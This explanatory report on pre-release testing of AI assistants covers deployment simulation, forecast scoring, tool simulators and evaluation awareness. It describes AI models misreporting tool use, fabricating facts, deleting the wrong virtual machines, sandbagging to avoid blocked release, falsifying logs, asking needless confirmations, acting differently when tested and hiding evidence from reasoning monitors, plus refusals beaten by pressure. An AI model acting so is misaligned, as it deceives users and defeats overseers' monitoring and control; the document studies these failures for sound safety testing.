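A tester can measure how an assistant's failures change over a long conversation by making the same request at different points. In a test of a pharmacy assistant, a customer mentions warfarin in her first message, chats about deliveries and parking, and asks for ibuprofen at message 5, 50 or 200. If the assistant fails more often at message 200, it may have lost track of the warfarin. A second version would show whether that is the reason by having her mention the warfarin again just before she asks. In a third, she spends the conversation arguing that doctors worry too much. If only that version produces more failures, the assistant is giving way to pressure.

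A model's answers can get worse even in a short conversation. In two of the 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read, the model began with a correct answer and added wrong ones after the person supplied more details.

Simulated users are appealing for testing long conversations because few people will write 200 messages to a pharmacy for pay. But the simulators in these studies handled fairly brief customer-service tasks. Zhou and colleagues recommend checking whether the conclusions hold in longer interactions, where Seshadri and colleagues suspect that differences in individual style and culture matter more. Simulated customers may also finish too soon. In one tau-bench task, a person took eight turns to return an air purifier, while GPT-4o, playing the same customer, took three. If testers let simulated customers like this decide when to stop, they will collect very few long conversations.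 They can avoid this by starting from a long conversation that a real user has already had, as deployment simulation does.

### Choosing between scripts, simulated users and people

A tester can use the simplest test that includes the step where the failure could happen. A script is enough to check how the assistant responds to a particular message. If the failure depends on what the assistant asks or does over several turns, the tester needs at least a simulated user. Any claim about what people will say, understand or do next has to be tested with people.

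| Method | What it can show | Where it misleads | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Whether the assistant can give a wrong answer to a known message, and whether a new version is better or worse on it | Leaves out what people forget to mention and what they do with the answer | Very low, and easy to repeat for every version |
| Simulated user | Whether a failure can arise over several turns, and roughly how many versions compare | Tends to be too cooperative, too uniform and closer to some groups than others | Low, plus a human check of the simulator |
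| People playing a part | What users leave out, how they read the answer, and how groups differ | Nobody is really ill, and participants may not care much | Pay, recruitment and weeks of work |
| Real users under supervision | How people with a real need fare | Small numbers, and the supervisors may change how people behave | High, with staff ready to step in |

Testing with people can be cheaper than companies might expect. The 1,298 people in the Oxford trial earned £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total, excluding fees and the doctors' time. The four shopping tasks in Seshadri and colleagues' study took each person 35 to 40 minutes. In the laboratory trial, by contrast, 153 participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, about 22,600 hours altogether, and the result was still uncertain because so few of them finished. Before a trial of that size, it is worth paying for a small pilot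 to find out how often people succeed without AI.

When testing a model for dangerous skills, a company can often start with scripts and experts. If experts who try hard can't get useful help from the model, a beginner probably won't either, and the company can put off the expensive trial with beginners. If experts do get useful help, beginners might still fail, but the company has reason to run the trial or, when there is no time, to apply the safeguards as though beginners would succeed.

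Tests with simulated users and tests with people also work well together. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every area and includes easy and hard ones. If the two sets of results differ on which agent is better, the company should rely on the results from people.

The pharmacy could run its 200 scripted prompts on every new version and have simulated customers try the few versions that pass. Before release, it could give 200 people a card describing the customer with the sore knee. It would record how many mention the warfarin, how many receive the warning, and how many then say they would avoid the ibuprofen. With 200 people, each percentage has a margin of error of up to seven points. If 40 of them are Welsh speakers, the margin for that group is about 15 points, which is small enough to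 reveal a serious problem but not a slight one. If most people forget the warfarin, the pharmacy should make its assistant ask about other medicines, and then change the simulated customers so they forget it too.

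## Predicting failures by replaying real conversations

The pharmacy has records of last month's conversations, so it doesn't have to invent every test customer. Some real customers didn't mention warfarin or misspelled it, and one asked about ibuprofen halfway through a complaint about a late delivery. Before releasing a new version of its assistant, the pharmacy can give that version the same conversations, each cut off after one of the customer's messages, and read its replies.

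OpenAI uses this method, called *deployment simulation*, on its own models. Williams and colleagues tested it with conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. GPT-5 was the starting point, and for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 they compared the predicted failure rates with the rates they measured in actual ChatGPT use.

### From old conversations to a forecast

A tester first takes a random sample of users' messages from the current model's recent production traffic and cuts off each conversation after the sampled message. Every message has the same chance of selection, so each kind of request makes up about the same share of the sample as of the traffic. The tester gets something like Musa's operational profile without having to list the operations.

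The unreleased model then writes the next answer in a setting as close to the real product as the tester can make it. This answer replaces the current model's answer to that message, but the current model's earlier answers stay in the conversation.

An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of failure that nobody has listed, and the tester adds any important ones. The tester then chooses a grader for each kind of failure, and nobody may change the graders after that. The predicted rate for each kind of failure is the share of new answers that its grader marks as failures.

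After the release, the tester runs the same graders on a sample of the new model's real conversations to check whether the predicted rates were close, whether each failure became more or less common as predicted, and whether the list left out anything important. The tester keeps the graders unchanged because rewording one after seeing the real results could make a bad forecast look good.

Suppose the pharmacy replays 50,000 messages, and the new version falsely claims to have booked a call in 30 of its answers. The forecast is then 60 invented bookings per 100,000 turns. If the real rate is 90, the forecast was too low by a factor of 1.5.

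Williams and colleagues write $X$ for the unreleased model and $Y$ for the current one, and $X \to Y$ for a replay in which $X$ answers messages from $Y$'s conversations. For a failure of kind $c$, $r_c(X \to Y)$ is the simulated rate and $r_c(X)$ is the rate in real use. The *multiplicative error* of the forecast is

$$E_c = \max\left(\frac{r_c(X \to Y)}{r_c(X)},\; \frac{r_c(X)}{r_c(X \to Y)}\right)$$

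A perfect forecast has an error of 1. For harassment by GPT-5.4, the forecast was 36.5 cases per 100,000 turns and the real rate was 63.4, so the error was 63.4 ÷ 36.5, or about 1.7. A forecast of 110 would have been too high by the same factor.

A ratio suits rare failures better than a difference does. An error of ten cases per 100,000 hardly matters for a failure that occurs 300 times, but it matters a lot for one the tester expected to see twice. Ratios don't work when a count is zero, so Williams and colleagues add half a case to every count and one to the total number of answers. A failure that never appears in 200,000 answers therefore gets a rate of 0.25 per 100,000.

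### How good the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of the three earlier models. Graders based on GPT-5 looked for 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were forms of forbidden content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty or evasion, such as inventing a tool's results.

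Williams and colleagues compared the method with two simpler forecasts. One used OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts, taken from past conversations in which its models had failed. The other assumed that the new model would fail at the same rate as the last one.

The difficult prompts covered only nine of the 11 kinds of forbidden content. Over the three releases, the real rates of these nine kinds rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in seven. With smaller changes included, the replays were right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

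Three of the six large changes that the difficult prompts missed involved extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the scores could not show a change. Without these three cases, the replays were right about nine out of ten changes and the difficult prompts about seven, a difference that could easily be chance. But leaving them out would be too generous to the difficult prompts, since a test that can't register a rise is a poor warning of one. The replays also provided little evidence about extremism. They correctly predicted that it would become more common with GPT-5.4, but the simulated rates were only 0.8 and 1.3 per 100,000, or roughly one case against two in a sample of about 200,000 answers.

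Predicting the rates themselves is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5, with the worst errors about ten times larger. The table shows seven of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 turns.

| Failure | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate | Error of the forecast | Error if assuming no change |
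|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

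The replay's forecast for lying about tools was very accurate. The rate had tripled, which no one could have known from GPT-5.2's record. For fabricated facts, the old rate was a much better predictor than the replay.

Across all 20 categories, the median error calculated from the published rates is about 1.5 both for the replays and for assuming no change. The replays were wrong by more than a factor of two in five categories, and the no-change assumption in seven. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and real rates over the three releases, on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the rates range from about one to several hundred per 100,000, so anyone who knew roughly which failures were common would get a high correlation.

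### The preregistered test

Before looking at the results for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues had registered how they would score the forecasts. If a grader finds $K$ failures in $N$ real answers and the forecast was $p$, the score is

$$L(p) = -\left[\frac{K}{N}\ln p + \left(1 - \frac{K}{N}\right)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

The score measures how surprising the real count would be to someone who believed the forecast, so lower is better. A forecast that is off by a given factor scores worse when the failure is common, so a few common failures can largely determine the average.

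By this measure, the replays did slightly worse on average than assuming that nothing would change, although they did better in 11 of the 20 categories. Their better predictions for lying about tools and worse predictions for fabricated facts almost cancelled out, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining gap.

Williams and colleagues point out that many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which makes a prediction of no change hard to beat. The replays had a smaller error than that prediction in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. Large changes are the ones a company most needs to know about. But selecting the categories that changed a lot guarantees that the no-change prediction will do badly, and a tester can't select them before release.

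The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release they made the replays more realistic, and they registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. They then found two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods, and correcting these made the replays look worse by comparison.

| Forecasts | Better than assuming no change | Better than the difficult prompts |
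|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 categories (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| 20 April, after release but before anyone saw the results | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| 20 April forecasts, after the corrections | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable if the replays had no advantage. Williams and colleagues say that the last figure, 0.047, should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the results.

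OpenAI's summary describes the GPT-5.4 predictions as preregistered, and both sets were. But only the March set could have informed the decision to release the model, and it did not significantly beat either rival. The update was reasonable, and the April forecasts are still a real test because the outcomes could not have influenced them. However, they are better evidence of what the improved method can do than of what OpenAI knew at the time of the release decision.

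### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. A customer who asks what 12 boxes of plasters cost might get the right total but wrongly believe that the assistant had looked something up.

The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, where it was the most common misbehaviour OpenAI tracked. Users had never encountered it in GPT-5. Williams and colleagues later found it by replaying GPT-5's conversations with GPT-5.1 and running their automated audit on the answers. A replay can reveal failures that are absent from the old conversations because the new model writes the answers.

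The researchers already knew about calculator hacking when they ran this audit, and they call the result "limited positive evidence" that the method can find new failures. The result concerns only one behaviour, which is fairly common.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of turns, and their audit of about 700,000 conversations found none. A failure at that rate would appear about 20 times in a sample that size. The conclusion depends on the assumption that the audit detects any new failure that appears at least ten times.

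Results from a different OpenAI monitor, which checks coding agents, suggest some caution about that assumption. The monitor rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes how staff removed one known category of misbehaviour at a time from the monitor's instructions, to see how it would rate a failure nobody had described to it. Of the cases that deserved a 3, the monitor rated 95% at 2 or higher, but fewer than half at 3. Staff mainly reviewed cases rated 3 or 4, so they might never have read most of these cases. OpenAI was working on ways to pass unusual cases with lower ratings to human reviewers.

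Once calculator hacking was on the list, OpenAI could try to predict its rate. OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The forecast had made the problem appear nearly solved, since GPT-5.2's real rate was 11.0. Chance can't explain the error, because the forecast corresponds to about three cases in 200,000 replayed answers, and the real rate would have produced about 70.

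### Separating the sources of error

A forecast can go wrong because the replay differs from the real product, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. After release, a tester can separate the two by replaying the new model's own conversations with the new model. For GPT-5.4, the full error is the product of two ratios:

$$\frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4 \to 5.2)} = \frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}$$

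The first ratio on the right compares real use with a replay of the same traffic by the same model, so any difference comes from the replay environment. The second compares two replays by the same model in the same environment, so any difference comes from the conversations.

The ratios can reinforce each other or cancel out. If the pharmacy's replay produces half as many invented bookings as the real product would, and customers start asking for calls twice as often, the forecast will be a quarter of what it should be. If they ask half as often instead, the forecast will be exactly right, and the pharmacy may not find out that its replay is faulty.

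For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the worst errors. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The change in conversations can therefore explain a factor of at most 2.5 in the error for calculator hacking, and the environment must explain a factor of at least eight. They suspect the main cause was that the software they used to generate the answers differed from the software that serves ChatGPT's users. They have since fixed this.

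They regard the finding as good news because repairing software should be easier than predicting how millions of people will change their habits. That is fair, but only later forecasts can show whether the repair worked.

The choice of old conversations also matters. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period to cover more kinds of use and even out the seasons. They later found that failure rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although the largest changes came with new models. The weekly variation could have come from changes in what users asked or from OpenAI's adjustments to ChatGPT's instructions during these periods. Even so, the most recent conversations are probably the best to replay.

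### Comparing one replay with another

Comparing replays from two models can remove a bias that affects both in the same way. OpenAI took this approach for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released in July 2026. It took GPT-5.5's conversations, replayed them with both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and reported the difference between the two replays.

The earlier harassment figures show how this can help. When GPT-5.2 answered messages from its own conversations, the simulated rate was 37.6 per 100,000 but the real rate was 56.0, so the replay missed about a third of the cases. GPT-5.4's simulated rate was 36.5, or 3% lower. Applying that 3% fall to GPT-5.2's real rate gives a forecast of about 54 for GPT-5.4. This is much closer to GPT-5.4's real rate of 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5.

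The correction doesn't always improve the forecast. For help with non-violent crime, the uncorrected forecast of 12.0 was close to the real rate of 11.4, and the correction would have lowered it to 8.0.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the replays predicted that GPT-5.6 would produce about as much forbidden content as GPT-5.5. The only significant changes were a 40% rise in forbidden sexual content and a fall of about 40% in bad responses on mental health. OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and it did not adjust for testing many categories. About one category in ten would therefore seem to have changed even if none had, so one of these two changes could well be noise.

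OpenAI also checked the replay by giving GPT-5.5 its own conversations and comparing the results with real use. The median error was 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misbehaviour. Most of the errors for forbidden content were small enough to be due to chance, but several for misbehaviour were not. The replays showed no calculator hacking by GPT-5.6 Sol. Given the forecast for GPT-5.4, this would be reassuring only if the improved replay also reproduced the real rate of calculator hacking for a model known to do it.

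The GPT-5.6 card should also have scored the forecasts that OpenAI published for GPT-5.5 in April, but OpenAI had changed its software too much to make a fair comparison. In April it predicted about 56 cases of harassment per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.5, and in July it predicted 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet the July replays showed no significant difference in harassment between the two models. Most of the gap must come from changes in how OpenAI measures harassment, so comparing the two cards would suggest a large improvement that probably didn't happen.

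In a forum post about the method, Williams and colleagues write that safety tests should be "forecasts with post-release scorecards". GPT-5.5 has no such scorecard, but OpenAI says it will prioritize scoring its forecasts in future. A company can make scoring easier by keeping a working copy of the old software and graders until it has scored the forecasts it made with them.

### Replaying the work of coding agents

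Replaying a chat requires little more than its text. Replaying a coding agent's task is harder because the agent may call tools hundreds of times to read files, run programs or send requests over a network, and those files have changed by the time of the replay. Running the unreleased model on live systems would be dangerous, since it could delete data or leak secrets during the test.

Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools. When the agent asks to open a file or run a command, this *tool simulator* writes the reply. They gave it four aids:

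- the record of the original task, so that the same request gets the same reply
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated environment where the simulator can run many commands for real
- a database of past requests to tools and the replies
- access to network services that lets it read but not change anything

The original record also preserves accidents, such as a brief service outage, which are worth keeping because agents often misbehave when a tool fails unexpectedly.

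The researchers tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI's own employees. They showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 the real ending of a task next to a simulated one and asked which was real. Without the aids, the judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing.

The team had spent eight rounds improving the simulator's instructions against this kind of judge, and a different judge might notice other things. When OpenAI repeated the test for GPT-5.6 Sol, with that newer model as the judge, the simulated ending won 42% of the time, which is still fairly realistic. But simulated endings might contain more or fewer failures than real ones even if no judge could tell them apart, so comparing failure rates directly is more useful. OpenAI found that when GPT-5.4 redid its own tasks with simulated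 tools, the rates of misbehaviour were "just about, within error bars" of the real ones.

The replays suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would be more likely than GPT-5.5 to do things that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. When OpenAI's staff then used the model, such acts increased by about as much as predicted, though they remained rare. In one case, a user had authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). The agent couldn't find them where it looked, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others, and may have destroyed unsaved work.

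This prediction was slightly easier than the ones for ChatGPT, because some of the replayed tasks came from people using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol and so already reflected some of the ways people used the new model.

Giving two models the same tasks also helps explain differences between them. OpenAI sorted the flagged cases for GPT-5.5 by what the user had wanted and what the agent did wrong, which is more useful to an engineer than knowing only that the overall rate was higher. Compared with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on which code it could change, or started making changes when the user had only asked a question.

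In September 2026, OpenAI used the method on GPT-6 Astra. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the model received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks all came from OpenAI's own staff, who probably give agents longer and stranger jobs than most customers do, so the company treats such results as evidence about risks inside OpenAI, not as a forecast for everyone else.

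### Public conversations as a substitute

People outside OpenAI, who can't replay its users' private conversations, can instead replay WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to let them publish the conversations without identifying details.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final answer for 100,000 WildChat conversations, and compared the failure rates with those in real use. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they replayed OpenAI's recent private conversations. From the WildChat replays, they correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

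This accuracy is surprisingly good for conversations that were two or three years old. It is enough to distinguish a failure that happens once in 1,000 answers from one that happens once in 100,000, but not to tell whether a new model is 50% worse than the last. A regulator might find the method useful for a first look at a model, and would then want the company's own figures.

The average also hides large differences between categories. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the analysis with two older models added. Replays of WildChat reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at close to its real rate. But for the six categories most closely tied to agents' work, including calculator hacking, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat contains hardly any such work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations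 had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting.

Outsiders face another obstacle because many of the graders for misbehaviour read the model's private reasoning, which companies seldom publish. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the graders, the average error for these categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found the greatest loss of accuracy for concealed uncertainty, which makes sense because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

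Researchers can also use public data to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned answers. Eleven of the models had also been tested with Petri, Anthropic's automated auditor, and the two methods ranked the same model higher in 53 of 55 pairs.

This agreement is odd, since Petri's scenarios are meant to provoke serious misconduct and WildChat consists largely of ordinary exchanges such as homework questions and greetings. A model's everyday failures may be a good predictor of how it behaves when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that Petri's overall scores might mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as making things up. They don't know which explanation is right. They also admit that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing the judge with o3 hardly changed the ranking,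 but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share that bias.

Only the other companies can check such results against real use of their own models. Williams and colleagues ask them to do so, partly because WildChat consists of ChatGPT conversations and so may predict the behaviour of OpenAI's models better than that of others.

### Where old conversations mislead

New features are the clearest problem for replay. If the pharmacy's next assistant can book calls, last month's customers won't have asked it to move or cancel one, so replaying their conversations will reveal little about how it handles such requests. Williams and colleagues warn that their results, which come from fairly similar models, are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. Use can also shift without new features, as when a bad flu season brings the pharmacy many questions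 that were rare in August.

Simulating only the next answer leaves out what would have happened afterwards. If the new version gives a vague warning about ibuprofen, a real customer might ask what it meant and get a clear answer, or might take the tablets, but the replay ends before either can happen. Another problem is that the old model wrote the earlier answers. If the new version would have asked about other medicines at the start, the replay puts it in a conversation where nobody did, which may make it look worse than it is. Simulating more turns would require a simulated user, with all the faults that simulated users have, and Williams and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

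Replaying a long conversation can show whether the new model answers a real user's 200th message badly, but not whether the new model's own earlier replies would have led the user to send that message.

Privacy rules determine which conversations a company can replay. The ChatGPT study covered only users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It left out business accounts, developers who reach the models through their own software, and Temporary Chats, which people may well choose for their most sensitive questions. For technical reasons, it also left out conversations with attached files. The pharmacy's replays would similarly miss embarrassing complaints if the customers who had them refused to let it keep their chats.

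Removing personal details can also distort the results. In its replays for GPT-5.5, OpenAI saw a rise in fabricated facts but suspected that some were false alarms caused by this step. If software has replaced a customer's name or address with something else, a grader may wrongly conclude that the assistant made it up.

Some common worries about tests, such as the model recognizing that it is being tested, apply less to replays. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations were tests, the model classified replays as tests about as often as it did real conversations. But any sample of practical size will still miss extremely rare failures, so Williams and colleagues want companies to keep red teaming.

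A forecast can also match the rate measured after release while both are wrong, because the same graders produce both figures. If the pharmacy's grader misses half of all invented bookings, it will do so both before and after release, so the two figures will match but both will be half the true rate. People can discover this only by checking a sample of the answers by hand.

This problem may be getting worse for misbehaviours that graders detect by reading a model's reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and better at controlling what it wrote there. A fall in the measured rate of fabricated facts, for example, could mean that the model fabricates less or that its reasoning shows less evidence of fabrication.

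## Checking that the test setting matches the deployed product

Real customers' messages make a test more realistic, but the pharmacy could still be testing something other than what its customers will use. The assistant may recognise the test and behave better than usual. The testers may use the model without the instructions and filters it has in the pharmacy's app, or test one copy when the pharmacy plans to run fifty together. A test that should be isolated may also turn out to be connected to the outside world.

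### When a model recognises a test

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness in three ways.

The researchers measured *detection when asked* by giving finished conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2, which classified each one as a test or real use. They measured *stated awareness* with a monitor that searched the model's private reasoning for explicit statements that its alignment was being tested, meaning roughly whether it behaves as its developers intend. The broadest measure was *metagaming*, reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the work. A model is metagaming if its reasoning mentions possible hidden tests while it repairs a program, even if that reasoning never addresses whether the job is real.

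| Conversations | Classified as a test when asked | Stated awareness | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed ChatGPT conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly working against people's wishes) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench (software repair) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
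| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (difficult questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

The detector recognised 98.9 to 100% of the runs in each traditional test as tests. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious format features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests often came from users trying out the model or wanting help with schoolwork.

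Replays were close to real use on all three measures. The percentages for stated awareness correspond to about 21 cases in the replays and 54 in real use, from samples of roughly 300,000 each. Chance would not easily explain that difference, but both rates are tiny.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one while it is working. The detector had instructions to look for tests and could read the whole conversation. In the tests for reward hacking, it identified every run as a test, but GPT-5.2 had stated in only 1.2% of them that it was in an alignment test. GPT-5.2 may have noticed in more of them without writing it down.

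Even a model that does notice may behave no differently. Let $a$ be the share of conversations in which the model recognises a test, rightly or wrongly. If it fails at rate $f_1$ in those conversations and $f_0$ in the others, its overall failure rate is

$$F = a f_1 + (1 - a) f_0$$

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant gives bad advice 2% of the time when it classifies a conversation as a test and 10% of the time otherwise. If it made that classification at GPT-5.2's rates, about 99% in tests and 5% in real use, its failure rate would be about 2.1% in the test and 9.6% with customers. If the two underlying failure rates, $f_1$ and $f_0$, were equal, the test would be accurate even if the assistant identified it every time.

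There is good evidence that the two rates sometimes differ. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which its model o3 occasionally remarked that a task looked like a test of alignment. The study found that this awareness influenced how often o3 misbehaved. According to the same post, awareness also influenced Claude Sonnet 4.5's test results.

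Models don't always behave better when they recognise a test. OpenAI examined an early stage of o3's training, before any safety training, and found that the share of alignment test runs in which o3 said it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. In many of those tests, o3 misbehaved at least as often at the end of this stage as at the start. This may be because a model can recognise a test and still misjudge what the testers want. For example, it might conclude that they will reward obedience when they are checking whether it refuses a dangerous instruction.

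Later training had mixed effects. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test of whether the model deliberately answers poorly after learning that a high score will prevent its release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misbehaviour from 1.7% to 10.8%. OpenAI could not yet tell from the log results whether o3 had learned to behave well for good reasons or had merely stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.

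A tester can begin by mixing test conversations with real ones, asking a separate model to tell them apart, and reading its reasons. The pharmacy's original warfarin prompt would probably look like an exam question, because it states all the facts and requires a yes-or-no answer. The pharmacy could rewrite it to sound like a customer's message, or replay real messages. Searching the assistant's reasoning for the word "test" is a weaker check, because o3 came to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be judging it.

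To find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, the tester has to vary only what the model has reason to believe. For instance, the tester might state in half the runs that a quality team will review the chat. Comparing runs in which the model mentioned a test with runs in which it did not could mislead, because the most artificial scenarios may also be the most tempting.

OpenAI varied the incentive in the test for deliberately poor answers. In one version a high score would block the model's release, and in the other a low score would. The model's reasoning about the evaluation increased during training only in the first version. A tester who measured awareness in one version could therefore misjudge it in the other.

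Training a model not to mention tests would be a risky fix. OpenAI warns that training directly against such reasoning may make a model better at avoiding detection. The tester would then lose one of the few signs that something was wrong.

### The model without the product around it

In a chatbot's website or app, the company adds standing instructions, web search, filters and sometimes information from partners to the model. For the 2026 American midterm elections, according to Tech Policy Press, OpenAI arranged to get voting information from Democracy Works and election results from the Associated Press. Anthropic also drew on Democracy Works and showed users banners. Testers who want thousands of answers often use software to send prompts directly to the model through a developer interface (API), which may lack some of these additions.

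This difference became the subject of a public dispute shortly before the elections. Innovating for the Public Good, a non-profit, had commissioned tests of seven chatbots on questions about voting and candidates in 63 close races. The researchers took their prompts word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported that 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. On these questions, Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten.

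McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported the problem for NPR, the American public radio network. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the companies' replies to NPR. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active, because the researchers had done part of their work through an API. The non-profit replied that, in a separate internal check, it had found Claude's answers through the API and the website comparable.

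Anthropic's explanation is plausible. A model that can't search the web must rely on its training data, which won't include a deadline that changed last month. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 with over 600 prompts about the midterms, the models searched the web 92% and 95% of the time, respectively, though searching doesn't guarantee a correct answer. But the non-profit's full set of 151,872 answers contained about 1.57 million citations, or roughly ten per answer. Many of the chatbots were evidently consulting sources, although we can't tell from an average across seven products whether Claude was.

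The testers' reply is relevant too, but how strong the evidence is depends on how many questions they compared. If they had put only 50 questions to Claude by each route, the difference between error rates of 33% and 20% could have been due to chance, so they could have missed a safeguard that prevents over a third of the errors, which is well worth having. Anthropic could settle the matter most easily, since it knows which safeguards were missing and could run the same questions by both routes.

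The ranking of the chatbots is also uncertain. If the researchers used some through an API and others through a website, part of the difference in accuracy could come from the method of access.

When Proof News journalists tested chatbots on election questions in 2024, two companies blamed the missing safeguards on the use of APIs, according to *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*. Anthropic said its election safeguards would come to the Claude chatbot first and that it hoped to improve the API's controls later.

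Many businesses build their products on an API, so a result obtained through an API may apply to the product their customers use. The pharmacy's assistant, for example, is built this way. If its developers tested the underlying model on the maker's website instead, they might credit their assistant with a search tool and filters that it doesn't have.

A tester can measure the effect of the route by sending the same questions both ways on the same day and having a grader mark the answers without knowing the route. Suppose the pharmacy does this with 300 questions and gets these results:

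| | App right | App wrong |
|---|---|---|
| API right | 230 | 10 |
| API wrong | 25 | 35 |

The assistant is wrong on 60 questions through the API and 45 in the app. The most informative questions are the 35 on which the two routes differ, 25 wrong only through the API and 10 wrong only in the app. If the route made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. The ten questions wrong only in the app are worth reading because something the pharmacy added, such as a filter that removed the warning about bleeding, may have caused the errors. Since a model can answer the same question differently each time, the pharmacy should also send some questions twice by the same route to see how often the answers change.

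NPR ran its own test, in which reporters played three New York voters and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. After the reporters said they were in a hurry and asked again, every chatbot except Google's Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and conservative voters. OpenAI objected that the test sought a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that people asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude during one week in late September.

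These replies concern how often people ask such questions and do not refute the finding that the refusals were easy to overcome. The 0.01% is also a share of conversations on all topics in a week more than a month before the election, so it would be a poor estimate of how often people asked on the eve of the vote.

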